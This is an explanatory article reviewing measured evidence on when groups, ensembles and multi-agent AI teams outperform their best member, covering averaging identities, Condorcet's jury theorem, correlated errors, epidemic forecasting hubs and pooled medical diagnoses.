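# When Groups Outperform Their Best Member: The Measured Evidence

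## What it means for a group to beat its best member

Juries, hospital boards, forecasting teams and committees all combine several judgments into one. Since the early twentieth century, researchers have measured whether the joint judgment is better than the separate ones, and in recent years they have asked the same about teams of AI models. Groups usually beat their average member but only sometimes beat their best one. *The Task Space*, by Hu and colleagues, reports an experiment on 20 tasks in which interacting groups outperformed a randomly chosen individual in 93% of conditions, but the best individual in only 26%.

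Those two percentages describe the same groups doing the same work and differ only in whom the groups are compared with. So "the group did better" is incomplete unless we know whom it did better than, how the researchers picked that person, and how much time or computing power each side could use.

### Four opponents

Suppose ten people take a 20-question test. Each has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning they would get 70% of such questions right over a very long run, and their mistakes are independent. The group's answers could be compared with any of four benchmarks, some of which are harder to beat than others.

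| Opponent | How to find its score | Expected score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | Take the mean of the ten scores, or draw one person at random | 14 |
| Best member in advance | Choose one person on earlier results, then look up that person's score on this test | 14 |
| Best member in hindsight | Mark this test, then take the highest score | about 17 |
| At least one member right | Count every question that anybody answered correctly | almost exactly 20 |

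The member identified in advance as the best ties with the average member here only because all ten are equally able. When members differ in ability and past results show it, the member with the best record is harder to beat than the average member.

The last row is the score of a group that always recognises the right answer when some member has it, so the relevant expert can change from one question to the next. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for teams of AI models under the name "At Least One Correct". A group can exceed this score only by reaching correct answers that no member started with. The score is lower when members tend to get the same questions wrong. It is usually well above the best member's score, and most of the classroom teams that Michaelsen and colleagues tested in 1989 scored between the two.

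### Weak and strong advantage

A group has a weak group advantage when it does better than its average member or a randomly chosen one. It has a strong group advantage when it does better than its best member, or than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Many papers use the terms "weak synergy" and "strong synergy" instead.

*When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) defines weak synergy as the group's score minus the mean of its members' scores, and strong synergy as the group's score minus the best member's. In the study, 146 Romanian students imagined surviving a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked 12 items by their importance for staying alive, first individually and then in 48 groups of about three. The score was agreement with an expert ranking. Weak synergy averaged −0.21 and strong synergy −5.50, so the groups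 roughly tied with their average member and scored clearly below their best one.

Definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. Pappu and colleagues count a team that matches its best member as having strong synergy, while the stricter definition requires the team to outperform that member.

Meslec and colleagues compared each group with its own members, who had already done the task once. The other common design compares real groups with nominal groups, which are sets of people who worked alone, matched in size to the real groups. Hu and colleagues had 193 people work alone, then compared random sets of three or six of them with groups that had interacted. This separates the effect of working together from the effect of having more people.

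The result also depends on how the researcher combines the solo work. In one task in *The Task Space*, participants thought up ways of sorting food into categories, and groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in a matching nominal group, whose members worked alone. Brainstorming researchers, however, normally pool the ideas of everyone in the nominal group and remove the duplicates. If the solo workers' ideas never overlapped and each worker were as productive as the best, a group of three would need more than three times the best individual's output to win, and 1.6 falls well short. The same data can therefore support the claim that groups are better at generating ideas or the claim that they are worse, depending on the baseline.

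### The best score is partly luck

The top score in the ten-person example averages 17.0 out of 20, even though nobody in the group is better than 70%, because it is the highest of ten noisy scores. Each person's score scatters around 14 with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2 points. The chance that any one person scores 16 or less is 0.893, so the chance that all ten do is 0.893¹⁰, or about 0.32. Somebody therefore scores 17 or more roughly two times in three.

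The member who got that 17 can expect to score 14 on the next test. A group whose joint answers are also 70% accurate is as skilled as each of its members, but its average score is three points below the 17. Even a group with a true accuracy of 80%, better than any of its members, averages 16 and still trails the top score.

Longer tests shrink the problem. On 200 questions, the best of the same ten people would score about 150, which is 75% instead of 85%. Larger groups make it worse, because it is more likely that someone gets lucky. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) drew groups of up to 15 from a pool of 101 radiologists who had read 182 mammograms, and found that the best member's score rose with group size. The paper attributes this to the greater chance that a large group contains a high performer. That is surely part of the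 reason, but the best score would rise somewhat even if all 101 were equally skilled. The pooled decisions still beat the best radiologist. Since luck inflates the score of a best member picked in hindsight, a group's win over that member is stronger evidence of the group's advantage than it looks, and a narrow loss is weaker evidence against it.

The same effect appears when the length of the contest changes. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas to nearly 2,000 people, and took the median or most popular response as the crowd's answer. The crowd ranked at about the 65th percentile of individuals on single questions, and at about the 85th over sets of 20 questions on one subject. The crowd's answers were the same in both calculations, but even the best individuals sometimes did badly, and most people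 who beat the crowd on one question could not do so over 20.

### Choosing between a group and an expert

Somebody who must decide today whether to consult a panel or a single expert does not have the final scores. They have track records, reputations and perhaps a hunch. For that decision the fair opponent is the best member in advance, and the best member in hindsight is an option nobody can actually take. (Hindsight is still useful for a different purpose, which is estimating how much of its members' knowledge a group wasted.)

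The difference between the two depends on how well past results predict future ones. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. This is only one economist, and larger samples give better evidence.

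D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, used four decades of predictions by 309 participants in a US survey of professional forecasters. They shuffled each quarter's errors at random among that quarter's participants, recalculated everyone's record, and repeated this 1,000 times. The shuffled records therefore reflect no skill. For current-quarter output, the real forecaster who did better than 95% of the others had an error score of 0.249, where lower is better. Shuffling produced scores between 0.156 and 0.326 for that position, so luck alone could account for the result. Among people with at least ten forecasts, the top forecasters beat chance on current-quarter inflation and year-ahead output, but not on current-quarter output or year-ahead inflation. The clearest finding was that a few forecasters were far worse than chance would explain.

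Whether some forecasters are really better than others is disputed. Forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, retested the question with a method that allows for such correlated errors and found convincing evidence that some individuals are better. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters’ Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, reached the same conclusion about probability forecasts. It seems most likely that forecasters in this field do differ in skill but that a short record is a poor guide to those differences.

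In other fields, track records are more useful. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied fantasy soccer, where participants pick real players and earn points from their performance, and found that many participants would do better by copying someone who had done well before. Reputation is less reliable when there are no scores to support it. According to *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), a group's average opinion is often more accurate than the member the group sees as most knowledgeable. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, pooled readings beat the best reader only when the readers were similarly able. The study still advises clinics that don't know their readers' individual accuracy to pool, because pooling at least beats the average reader.

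### Equal numbers and equal budgets

Ten people cost ten times as much as one. If they outperform one person, that may be a good reason to hire ten, but it does not show that they gained anything from working together. To test that, they must be compared with a nominal group of ten people who work separately. The equivalent test for AI models compares a group with a single model given the same computing budget. With AI models, it is easier to mistake the benefit of extra computing for a benefit of collaboration, because a single model can answer the same question many times and take a vote among its own answers.

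Researchers have often compared a multi-agent system, in which several copies of a model exchange messages over several rounds, with one copy answering once, even though the multi-agent system makes many more calls to the model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which the multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported results for a single model that could draw several answers. In 53 of the 123, the multi-agent system did not beat the single model when it could draw several answers. In one of the audited studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a majority vote over five answers with no debate reached 74.7%.

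The rule in *PACE* is sensible for people as well. A group gets credit for a gain only if it beats an opponent that used at least as many resources, and it gets no credit if an opponent did at least as well with no more resources. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and multi-agent systems the same limit on how much text they could generate while reasoning. On questions that require several linked steps, single models matched or beat the multi-agent systems at every limit except the lowest, which allowed too little text for useful reasoning.

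### Scoring probabilities

Probability forecasts can't be scored by counting right answers, so forecasting researchers mostly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.

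Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.09.

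Luck also affects the best Brier score, and over a few questions it can put an overconfident forecaster ahead. Suppose five independent events each have a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 100% every time gets a perfect score of 0 about one time in six, and on those occasions a forecaster who says 70% gets 0.09. Over many questions the 70% forecaster does better, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.30.

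### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People who call a group's performance superhuman can mean one of three things. The weakest is that the group is better than any of its members, which is just a strong group advantage. A panel of five drawn from the 101 radiologists could achieve this and still be worse than one of the 96 who were left out. A stronger meaning is that the group is better than any single person, including specialists who never took part. The strongest is that it is better than the best available expert or machine. A class of schoolchildren voting on long multiplications might beat every child in the class, and conceivably every living person at mental arithmetic, but not a pocket calculator. Most of the evidence on groups concerns the weakest meaning and is not by itself evidence for the other two.

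The distinction matters for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems on work that a single overseer cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper about making limited human supervision go further in training, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. If a plan combines many overseers because none is good enough alone, a weak group advantage does not help, and even with a strong one the group may be less capable than the system it is checking.

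## Averaging numerical estimates

In 1907 the English statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. There were 787 entries, according to Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*. The median guess, which has as many entries above it as below, was 1,207 pounds, only nine pounds too high.

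Galton's ox-weighing contest, usually presented as a triumph for crowds, shows a weak group advantage but not that a crowd beats its best member. The median guess was nine pounds off, and with nearly 800 entries, some visitors almost certainly came at least that close on their own. Galton used the median, whereas most later research uses the mean, which is mathematically simpler.

### The guarantee against the average member

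Suppose the true value is T, the members' estimates are x₁ to xₙ, and the mean of those estimates is m. Each member's error can be split into two parts:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². Now average this over all the members. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. What remains can be rearranged as:

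(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This is sometimes called the diversity prediction theorem. It follows from algebra alone, so it holds whether or not the members are competent, honest or independent. Since variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever any two members disagree.

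The identity is silent about the best member. Here are three groups of three people, each estimating a quantity whose true value is 100:

| Estimates | Mean | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean | Best member's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91, 103, 112 | 102 | 78 | 74 | 4 | 9 |
| 98, 110, 122 | 110 | 196 | 96 | 100 | 4 |
| 98, 110, 152 | 120 | 936 | 536 | 400 | 4 |

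In the top row, the mean is more accurate than every member. In the middle row, it is comfortably more accurate than the average member but much less accurate than the person who said 98. The bottom row shows that the identity does not imply that groups should seek out disagreement. Changing one estimate from 122 to 152 raises the spread from 96 to 536, but it raises the members' average error by even more, so the mean gets worse. Disagreement helps only if the members who add it are not too inaccurate.

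### Estimates on opposite sides of the truth

The average of two estimates has a smaller absolute error (distance from the truth) than the two people have on average only when one estimate is too high and the other too low. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, two researchers on judgment, called this "bracketing" in a 2006 paper. If the truth is 100 and two people say 90 and 130, their own errors average 20, but the mean of their estimates is off by only 10. If they say 110 and 130, their own errors still average 20, and the mean is also off by 20.

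Two unbiased people with independent, bell-shaped errors guess on opposite sides of the truth half the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the rate falls to about 30%. It falls to about 27% if the errors are independent but both people guess too high by one standard deviation on average.

Many people seem to assume that estimates never bracket the truth. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast attendance at a film series. The best forecaster was off by 10 people per film on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 answered 30. That is correct only if all five always err in the same direction. If their errors are unbiased, independent and bell-shaped, the answer is about 15.

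An error of 15 is half what most respondents expected, but still larger than the best forecaster's error of 10. Anyone who knew for certain which forecaster was best should have ignored the other four.

### The condition for beating the best member

Whether an average beats the best member depends on how accurate the members are, how much their errors overlap, and how far they lean in the same direction. Suppose that each of n members has the same bias b (the amount by which their estimates are too high or too low in the long run). Around that bias, their errors have variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

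b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average beats the best member over the long run if this is smaller than the best member's own expected squared error. As n grows, the formula approaches b² + rs². Extra members therefore wear away only the independent part of the error. If everyone guesses 7 too high, the expected squared error stays above 49 however many people take part. (Biases that differ from person to person are less harmful, because those in opposite directions cancel.)

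Averaging can improve on an expert's estimate even when everyone else in the group is much less accurate. Suppose the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 6 (a variance of 36), and the errors of nine other people each have a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100). If all ten are unbiased and their errors are independent, the simple average has a variance of (36 + 9 × 100)/100, or about 9.4, compared with 36 for the expert alone.

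If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average rises to 42.5 and the expert is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.32. With a correlation of 0.4, adding more people of the second kind brings the variance of the average closer to 40 but never below it, so even the average of the expert and a thousand of them would be less accurate than the expert alone.

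The simple average does worse than the expert partly because it weights everyone equally. With the same correlation of 0.4, giving the expert about 65% of the weight and dividing the rest among the other nine produces a variance of about 32, lower than the expert's 36. The nine still know something useful, but the simple average gives them too much weight. Choosing better weights requires knowing the accuracies and correlations, and estimates of these from a short record can be badly wrong.

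If two people's errors are unbiased and independent, with variance v for the better person and w for the worse, their average has variance (v + w)/4. This is less than v when w is less than 3v, so averaging beats the better person if the worse person's standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, w must be less than about 1.9v. The two best film forecasters have typical errors of 10 and 20, so even if their errors were independent, their average would be off by about 11, slightly worse than the better forecaster alone.

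### Select crowds

These calculations assume that somebody knows who the best member is. In practice, people often have to choose between averaging everyone's judgments and trusting whoever has done best so far. A compromise is to average the judgments of a select crowd, a small group chosen for past accuracy.

Mannes and colleagues compared these strategies on two data collections. The first held about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, made by nearly 1,400 people in laboratory studies and divided into 40 datasets. The second held about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made for six US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. The researchers picked the best members and the select crowds using only earlier results, so the "best member" here is the one identified in advance. In the table, 1.00 is the average member's absolute error, and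 lower is better.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best member on the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best member on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Select crowds chosen on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowds chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The select-crowd figures are means over crowds of different sizes, from two to ten people.

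On all six economic indicators, the average of everyone's estimates beat the member with the best whole record, but it did so in only 27 of the 40 laboratory datasets. In the other 13, some people were presumably better and their records showed it. Select crowds beat single best members in both collections. Their advantage over the full average is less certain, since only one of the four comparisons in the table, the one for economists chosen on their latest results, was statistically clear.

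*The wisdom of select crowds*, the published version of this research, recommends groups of about five. That is sensible given the formula above, because most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few members. Choosing five people also reduces the damage if one of them was chosen by luck.

In a further experiment by Mannes and colleagues, 80 students bet on forecasts of a US interest rate by 11 economists from the *Wall Street Journal* panel, over 24 half-year periods. The simple average of the 11 had a typical error of 0.48 percentage points, better than eight of the economists and worse than three, so in hindsight the group had no strong advantage. The students saw each period's results before choosing again, but only 16 of the 80 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. Students whose only options were one economist or the full average chose a single economist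 80% of the time.

In the same data, following the previous period's top two economists would have produced an error of 0.51, the top three 0.47 and the top six 0.46. The differences are small, and no one could have known in advance that six would be the best size.

Without past scores, people tend to rely on credentials. That seems risky, since *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports from a review of earlier research that in many fields, experience, education and peers' recommendations don't predict who will judge well under uncertainty. In the study itself, 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and turtle strandings. Pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, but participants also discussed their first answers before revising them,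 so the improvement can't all be credited to averaging.

### Steady accuracy over many questions

An average can come top over a series of questions even if some member beats it on every single one. Suppose three people answer three questions, with these errors:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | +9 | −6 | +1 |
| Question 2 | −6 | 0 | +9 | +1 |
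| Question 3 | +9 | −6 | 0 | +1 |
| Mean absolute error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

On each of the three questions, a different person gives the exact answer. Over all three, the average's error is a fifth of any individual's.

As a group grows, its average becomes more accurate relative to a typical member, but also more likely to lose to at least one member on any given question. If 28 unbiased members make independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Yet on any given question there is a 99% chance that at least one member lands within 1.9 of the truth, so even a good average should be expected to lose to someone on almost every question.

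The pattern does not hold when the same people keep giving the best estimates. This helps explain the results of Simoiu and colleagues, whose crowds ranked much higher over 20 questions on a subject than on single questions. The gain was smaller when individuals performed consistently. Hardly anybody was reliably good at estimating retail prices, and the crowd's rank rose by 32 percentage points. It rose by only 13 for the populations of countries, because some participants knew the subject and kept beating the crowd.

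Some of the forecasting systems described below use the median instead of the mean. The median is less sensitive to extreme estimates, but the identity and the variance formula apply to the mean.

### Epidemic forecasting hubs

Epidemic forecasting is probably the best practical test of averaging. Since 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected influenza forecasts from outside teams, and in 2020 it helped set up a similar hub for COVID-19. Each week the hubs combine the forecasts from the teams' computer models into one, called an ensemble. Teams submit their forecasts before the outcome is known, and the organisers can later compare the ensemble's accuracy with each team's.

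*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covered 79 weeks of forecasts of US deaths, made one to four weeks ahead. The main measure was the weighted interval score, which reflects how well a set of predicted ranges fits the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a simple forecast that next week will be like last week scores 1. The ensemble scored 0.61. The best contributor, a model from the University of Massachusetts, scored 0.63, and the worst scored 3.17.

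The ensemble showed a strong group advantage because it beat even the best of 26 contributors picked in hindsight. The margin was thin, and because the models' errors were related across states and weeks, it is hard to know how much of the margin was chance. But nobody knew in April 2020 which model would finish second, and most of the alternatives were much worse. The ensemble was also the only entry to beat the simple forecast in every location.

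The ensemble did well because it was consistent. Cramer and colleagues ranked the models for each combination of place, week and forecast length. The ensemble ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, which no other model did, but it produced the best forecast less often than any other model.

Correlated errors help to explain why the lead was so small. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, examined a set of models that predicted COVID-19 cases and found an average correlation between their errors of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the correlation within clusters was 0.82. The models drew on similar data and methods, so a nominally large ensemble contained only a few distinct points of view. (For yes-or-no judgments, the same problem can be expressed as an effective number of votes.)

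The variance formula can be used to estimate how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. Averaging 28 equally good, unbiased models would cut the typical error by 81% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.60, it would cut the error by only 22%, and adding more similar models could never raise this above 23%. In the data on deaths, the ensemble's absolute error was about 24% below that of the median model, which is roughly what the formula predicts. Such a close match is probably partly coincidence, because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the models were not equally good.

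The ensemble has done less well at forecasting influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that it ranked second of 23 entries in the first season and fifth of 18 in the second, though in both it was in the top half for nearly 80% of individual forecasts.

Here, following the previous season's winner would have beaten the ensemble. A Carnegie Mellon model won in 2021–22 and beat the ensemble again the next season, scoring 0.67 to the ensemble's 0.77 on the same kind of scale. Past results would not have identified the 2022–23 winner, however, because that model had done slightly worse than the simple forecast the year before.

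Two seasons are too few to settle the matter, and the ensemble did better over a longer period. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons up to 2024–25 in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found the CDC ensemble among the top performers in every one. No type of model was consistently the best. Being among the top performers is a weaker result than beating every contributor, but a health agency that must choose a model before the season starts may reasonably care more about avoiding a bad one than about finding the best.

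The worked example with the expert suggested that better weights could improve on a simple average. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested this on three influenza seasons from 2022 to 2025, weighting each model by its accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks. In every season at least one weighting scheme beat the CDC's unweighted median, by up to 20%, but it was not the same scheme each time. A weighted median based on the previous six weeks helped in the first two seasons and hurt in the third, when admissions changed direction more often.

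For national admissions in 2022–23, the three weighted means had 2.3 to 3.6 times the error of the unweighted median, while the weighted medians had errors fairly close to it. A few extreme forecasts probably distorted the means. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be the best choice until one weighting method performs well consistently over more seasons.

A good enough single model can still beat a hub. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes a Google system that writes and refines forecasting programs. The 2025 paper reports that the system's model had an average weighted interval score of 26 for COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, against 29 for the official ensemble. The comparison was retrospective, whereas the hub's teams forecast in real time. In a shorter test, 14 of the system's forecasting strategies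 beat the ensemble, and ten of those were hybrids that recombined existing models. Combining methods inside one program may capture some of the benefit that a hub gets from combining different programs' forecasts.

Ensembles are least reliable when an epidemic changes course. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging does not remove this error, which is the shared bias b in the formula. Mathis and colleagues found the same weakness in influenza forecasts. In one week of November 2022, as admissions climbed steeply, only 29% of the ensemble's one-week-ahead ranges contained the outcome, when 95% should have. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), CDC published an ensemble of 37 forecasts from 29 groups and warned that accuracy had again dropped during that season's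 rapid changes.

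## Voting and the cost of shared mistakes

Averaging works for quantities, but choices between two options, such as a jury's verdict or a radiologist's decision on whether to recall a patient, are usually combined by majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that such a vote can be far more reliable than any of the voters, under conditions that real groups only partly meet.

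### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns an odd number of people choosing between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority vote among three people is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises with each added pair of voters, approaching 100% as the group grows.

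With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7 that gives 0.343 + 0.441, or about 0.78. The table shows how often the majority is right in larger groups.

| Number of voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
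| 3 | 78% | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows the theorem in reverse. When voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

The theorem assumes that all voters are equally able, so a majority that outperforms one of them outperforms them all. This gives the group a strong advantage over the long run. Outperforming every member is much harder when one is better than the rest.

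### When a majority of three beats its best member

Suppose the best of three independent voters has accuracy p and the other two each have a lower accuracy q. The vote differs from the best member's answer only when the other two agree with each other and outvote the best. This helps if they are both right and the best member is wrong, which has probability q²(1 − p). It hurts if they are both wrong and the best member is right, which has probability (1 − q)²p. The vote therefore beats the best member when q²(1 − p) is larger than (1 − q)²p, or, after rearranging, when:

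(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p)

Each fraction is a voter's odds of being right. A best member with p = 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so the other two each need odds better than 2 to 1, which means an accuracy above two thirds. With partners who are each 75% accurate, the vote is right 86% of the time. With partners at 60%, it is right only 74% of the time, so the best member would do better alone, even though both partners are better than chance. A best member at 90% needs partners above 75%, and one at 99% needs partners above about 91%.

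If the two partners differ in accuracy, the product of their odds replaces the square. Partners who are right 75% and 60% of the time have odds of 3 and 1.5. The product, 4.5, slightly exceeds the best member's odds of 4, so the vote is right more often than the best member, 81% of the time compared with 80%.

Larger groups can make up for weaker members, but slowly. It takes 17 independent voters at 60% to match one person at 80%.

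Weighting the votes solves the problem in principle. Wolf and colleagues' mammogram study tested a rule that gave each radiologist a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. With these weights, the two partners can overrule the best member only when the condition above holds. For accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are about 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best member always decides and the group is right 80% of the time instead of 74%. With the radiologists, however, the weights improved accuracy only slightly. The review *Making better decisions in groups* also favours weighted votes in many cases, but as with weighted averages, someone has to know how reliable each member is.

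### The effective number of votes

Independence is the other assumption that real voters break. People who trained at the same school or read the same newspaper tend to make the same mistakes. The variance formula for averages offers a way to measure the overlap. If k voters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is r, the share of them voting correctly varies as much as it would among this many independent voters:

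k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the effective number of votes. Ten voters with r = 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent voters, and adding more voters with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 3.3.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012), people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Decisions by two different people correlated at only 0.02, while decisions by the same person a week apart correlated at 0.63. If errors correlate to the same degree, asking two people gives nearly two independent votes, and asking one person twice gives about 1.2.

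The effective number measures redundancy. It does not measure accuracy, and it cannot show whether a vote beats its best member. Here are five panels of three voters answering 100 questions:

| Pattern of mistakes | Members' accuracy | r | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Independent | 80%, 60%, 60% | 0 | 3.0 | 74% |
| All wrong on the same 10 questions, each wrong alone on 10 more | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.38 | 1.7 | 90% |
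| All wrong on the same 16 questions, each wrong alone on 4 more | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 84% |
| Each pair wrong together on 10 questions, never all three | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.38 | 1.7 | 70% |

The panel with only 1.2 effective votes is still more accurate than any of its members, because voting corrects the few mistakes that only one member makes. The panel whose members are 80%, 60% and 60% accurate has three effective votes but is less accurate than its best member.

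Two of the panels have 1.7 effective votes, yet one gains ten percentage points from voting and the other loses ten. The correlation reflects how often two members are wrong together, but the vote also depends on how the third member answers those questions. If the third is also wrong, the shared mistakes fall on fewer questions, but if the third is right, the other two outvote a correct answer. A low effective number is good evidence that adding more voters of the same kind will help little. Finding out whether the vote beats the panel's best member requires scoring both, and the same is true for panels of AI judges.

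Reducing redundancy can also lower accuracy. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) simulated voters who used a set of clues to decide which of two options was better. Skilled voters checked the most reliable clue first, while unskilled voters checked clues in random order. The skilled voters gave identical answers, so 100 of them were no better than one. When the clues were of similar quality, more than four unskilled voters could beat the skilled group because between them they looked at more clues. When one clue was much better than another, even 100 unskilled voters did far worse than one skilled voter.

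### Pooled medical diagnoses

Medical images are a good test of these ideas because many doctors can read the same image independently and researchers can check their answers. In data from Wolf and colleagues, the average radiologist recalled 76% of the women who had cancer and 34% of those who did not. Groups of five could recall 86% of the women with cancer at about the same rate of false alarms, or cut false alarms to 23% while detecting about as many cancers. The benefit levelled off at around nine readers.

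Groups of five achieved these results with a quorum rule, recalling a patient if the share of members in favour passed a chosen threshold, which need not be half. A quorum can work where a majority vote fails. Suppose 15 independent readers each spot only 40% of cancers but raise a false alarm for only 10% of healthy patients. A majority vote would recall just 21% of the patients with cancer. Recalling anyone flagged by at least four readers would catch 91%, with false alarms for about 6% of healthy patients. The threshold has to lie between the readers' rates of false and correct alarms, so whoever sets it must know roughly what those rates are.

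The groups of radiologists beat their best member on average, but some individual groups may have done worse. In 2016 a team led by Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied when groups of doctors beat their most accurate member, using more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. The team tested both majority voting and following the most confident doctor. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, a group could beat its best doctor only if its members were similarly accurate, and combining very unequal doctors gave worse results than relying on the best one. This held for groups of different sizes and for best members of different ability.

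The spinal imaging study, *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, quantified "similar". Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists each read 300 X-rays, of which 50 showed a serious abnormality. Another 14 each read one of three sets of 100 magnetic resonance images. The researchers formed every possible group of three and used 70% of the images to identify each group's best reader in advance. They then compared that reader with the group's majority vote on the other 30%, and repeated this 500 times with different splits.

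The study measured accuracy with Youden's J, which is the share of abnormal images a reader identified plus the share of normal images the reader cleared, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The vote beat the best reader when the members' J scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average, and lost when they differed by more.

The three-voter condition predicts something close to this. If the best reader is right about 80% of both normal and abnormal images, and the other two are at the limit of two thirds, the average difference in J between pairs of the three readers is 0.18. This predicted limit falls to 0.13 if the best reader is right 70% of the time and rises to 0.20 at 90%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the readers' errors were probably not independent and the same few people appeared in many of the groups.

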